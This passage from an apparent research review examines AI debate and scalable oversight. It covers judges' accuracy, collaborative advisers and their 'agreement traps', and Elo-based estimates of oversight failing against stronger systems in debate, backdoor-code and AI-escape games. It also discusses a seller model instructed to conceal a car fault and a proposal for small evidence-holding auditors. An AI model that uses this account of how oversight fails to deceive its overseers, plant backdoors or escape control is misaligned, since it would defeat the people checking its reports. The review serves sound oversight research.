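| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In a separate group of people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

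The title suggests a stronger result for human judges than the data support. People started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they would have made about half of their improvement if the debate had only led them to abandon their first answers and guess again. They ended nine points ahead of the people who had a single adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each condition, that gap could easily be due to chance. The model judges had less room to improve because they already knew most of the answers.

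Gemma's result matters most for auditing. This small judge could answer many of the questions correctly before the debate, but it did no better than guessing after reading the arguments of two much more capable models. The debate may have persuaded it to give up correct answers, or the long transcript may simply have confused it.

People may be similarly vulnerable on subjects they know little about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if the listener initially had little confidence. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth.

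Carro and colleagues chose not to give the debaters a passage hidden from the judges. They argue, following Kenton and colleagues, that advanced AI systems will differ from their supervisors in many ways, including reasoning, creativity, factual knowledge and persuasiveness. Hiding a passage reproduces only one of these differences. They therefore used debaters that scored higher than the judges on general benchmarks, and measured what each judge knew before the debate. They acknowledge that some of the model judges were close to the debaters in ability.

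Studying gaps in ability makes sense when the question is whether people can supervise far more capable systems, but a gap in ability alone can't show how much privileged information helps. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. An experiment would have to vary ability and information independently to separate their effects.

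### Advisers that can change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues let the two models cooperate. They chose 620 difficult questions on which two advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. In each round, the advisers looked for the *crux*, the specific premise or step behind their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The advisers stopped when they agreed or after five rounds. The judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then gave a final answer.

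Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy when the advisers cooperated, compared with 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent advisers and 19.6% without help. One of the two answers was always right, so picking at random would score 50%, and the debates did not help judges choose. The gain from cooperation depended on which models were the advisers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges did better after independent advice (59.3%) than after cooperation (56.5%).

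The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed little. It accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the method mainly tests whether the advisers agree on the correct answer. When they agree on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost always accepts it. A judge that always followed the adviser with the better record on past questions would have averaged 64.6%.

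The method assumes that the advisers are broadly honest and that their confidence is a reasonable guide to their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues accept that the method offers no special protection against a dishonest model. An auditor checking for fabrications can't assume this honesty in the audited model. Cooperation could also lead a well-informed model to defer to its partner. GPT-4o switched to its partner's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, and in many of these it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

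### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Debate is one of four games that Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used to estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

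1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win one game in eleven. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game, and fitted lines showing how these ratings rose with general ability.

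The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time. The estimated success rates against a system 400 points stronger, using the best number of steps for each game, are as follows.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
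|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden fault added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Later work sometimes summarises these figures as a success rate below 52%, which hides how much the games differ. The 52% comes from debate, where a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. A player acting at random almost never wins the other three games, so 13.5% at Mafia may reflect more real oversight than 51.7% at debate.

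The reasons for failure differed too. In debates on one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

All of these figures are extrapolations from fitted lines, and researchers prompted the models to act as adversaries. Engels and colleagues varied the players' ability but not the overseer's evidence, so their estimates do not show how much of a 400-point gap better evidence could make up for.

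### A small debater with the evidence

None of these experiments put a small debater with the evidence against a large one without it. The closest is in *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), where one model tried to sell another a used car with a failing transmission. The seller knew about the fault and had instructions to hide it. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller concealed something. The small monitor's warnings made buyers walk away more often, but less capable buyers were less able to act on them and still accepted bad deals. The experiment differs from the missing one because the seller also had the evidence and the monitor did not have to defend its warnings.

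Suppose a frontier model claims a drug worked in a trial, and a small model disagrees because it has the hospital's unpublished report. The small model quotes the line "no difference between the groups", and a program confirms that the line is in the report. The frontier model can no longer win by inventing a different result. It can still argue that the line refers to a minor outcome, and the small model may not be capable enough to answer. So a quotation helps more with claims that depend on a plain fact than with those that depend on interpretation. The quotation can also fail if the judge disregards it, as some graders did with reference answers that contradicted their beliefs.

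If the small model learned the result in training and has nothing to quote, the judge hears one model say that the drug failed and another give a fluent explanation of why it worked. Khan and colleagues warn that a debater can invent a consistent story when the judge has no way to check it, and that knowledge in a model's weights is hard to cite. The small model might prove that it had seen the report by reproducing a canary planted in it, but this would not show that it remembered the result correctly.

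Quotations also filter out the small model's mistakes, because a model that gets a result wrong will usually find no passage to support it. Suppose that 2% of claims are false, and that the small model objects to 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. An objection then raises the probability that a claim is false from 2% to about 8%. Now suppose that the small model must support each objection with a verified quotation, and can do so for the same 80% of false claims but only 1% of true ones. An objection then raises the probability from 2% to 62%.

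Without quotations, the judge's best evidence is how often the small model has been right about similar claims. In the example, the small model is four times as likely to object to a false claim as to a true one. If the frontier model defends true and false claims equally well, its eloquence does not change that ratio. A judge could use the ratio without hearing a debate, and hearing one might make the judge less accurate.

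Some claims can't be refuted with a quotation. For example, no single line of a command log shows that a test run is missing. If the log is complete and independent, the judge could instead ask the audited model to quote the entry for the run, or have a program search for it.

Giving the evidence only to the small model also removes a safeguard against selective quotation. If the small model quotes a result for one group of patients and leaves out the overall result, a frontier model without access to the report can't point out the omission. The auditor could fix this by recording the frontier model's claim before showing it the report. The frontier model could then expose a misleading quotation but couldn't adjust its claim to fit the evidence.

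The small model should also use the evidence to choose a side before it sees the frontier model's argument, as Elasky and colleagues' critic did. A model assigned to attack every claim would attack true ones too, and one that could switch sides during the exchange might defer to its more fluent opponent.

To test this arrangement, researchers could have the same two models debate the same claims, giving the evidence to the small model in some debates and the large one in others, with and without quotations. They should also have the judge read the record without a debate. If the judge did just as well, as Kenton and colleagues' results suggest it might with a short record, the debate would be unnecessary.
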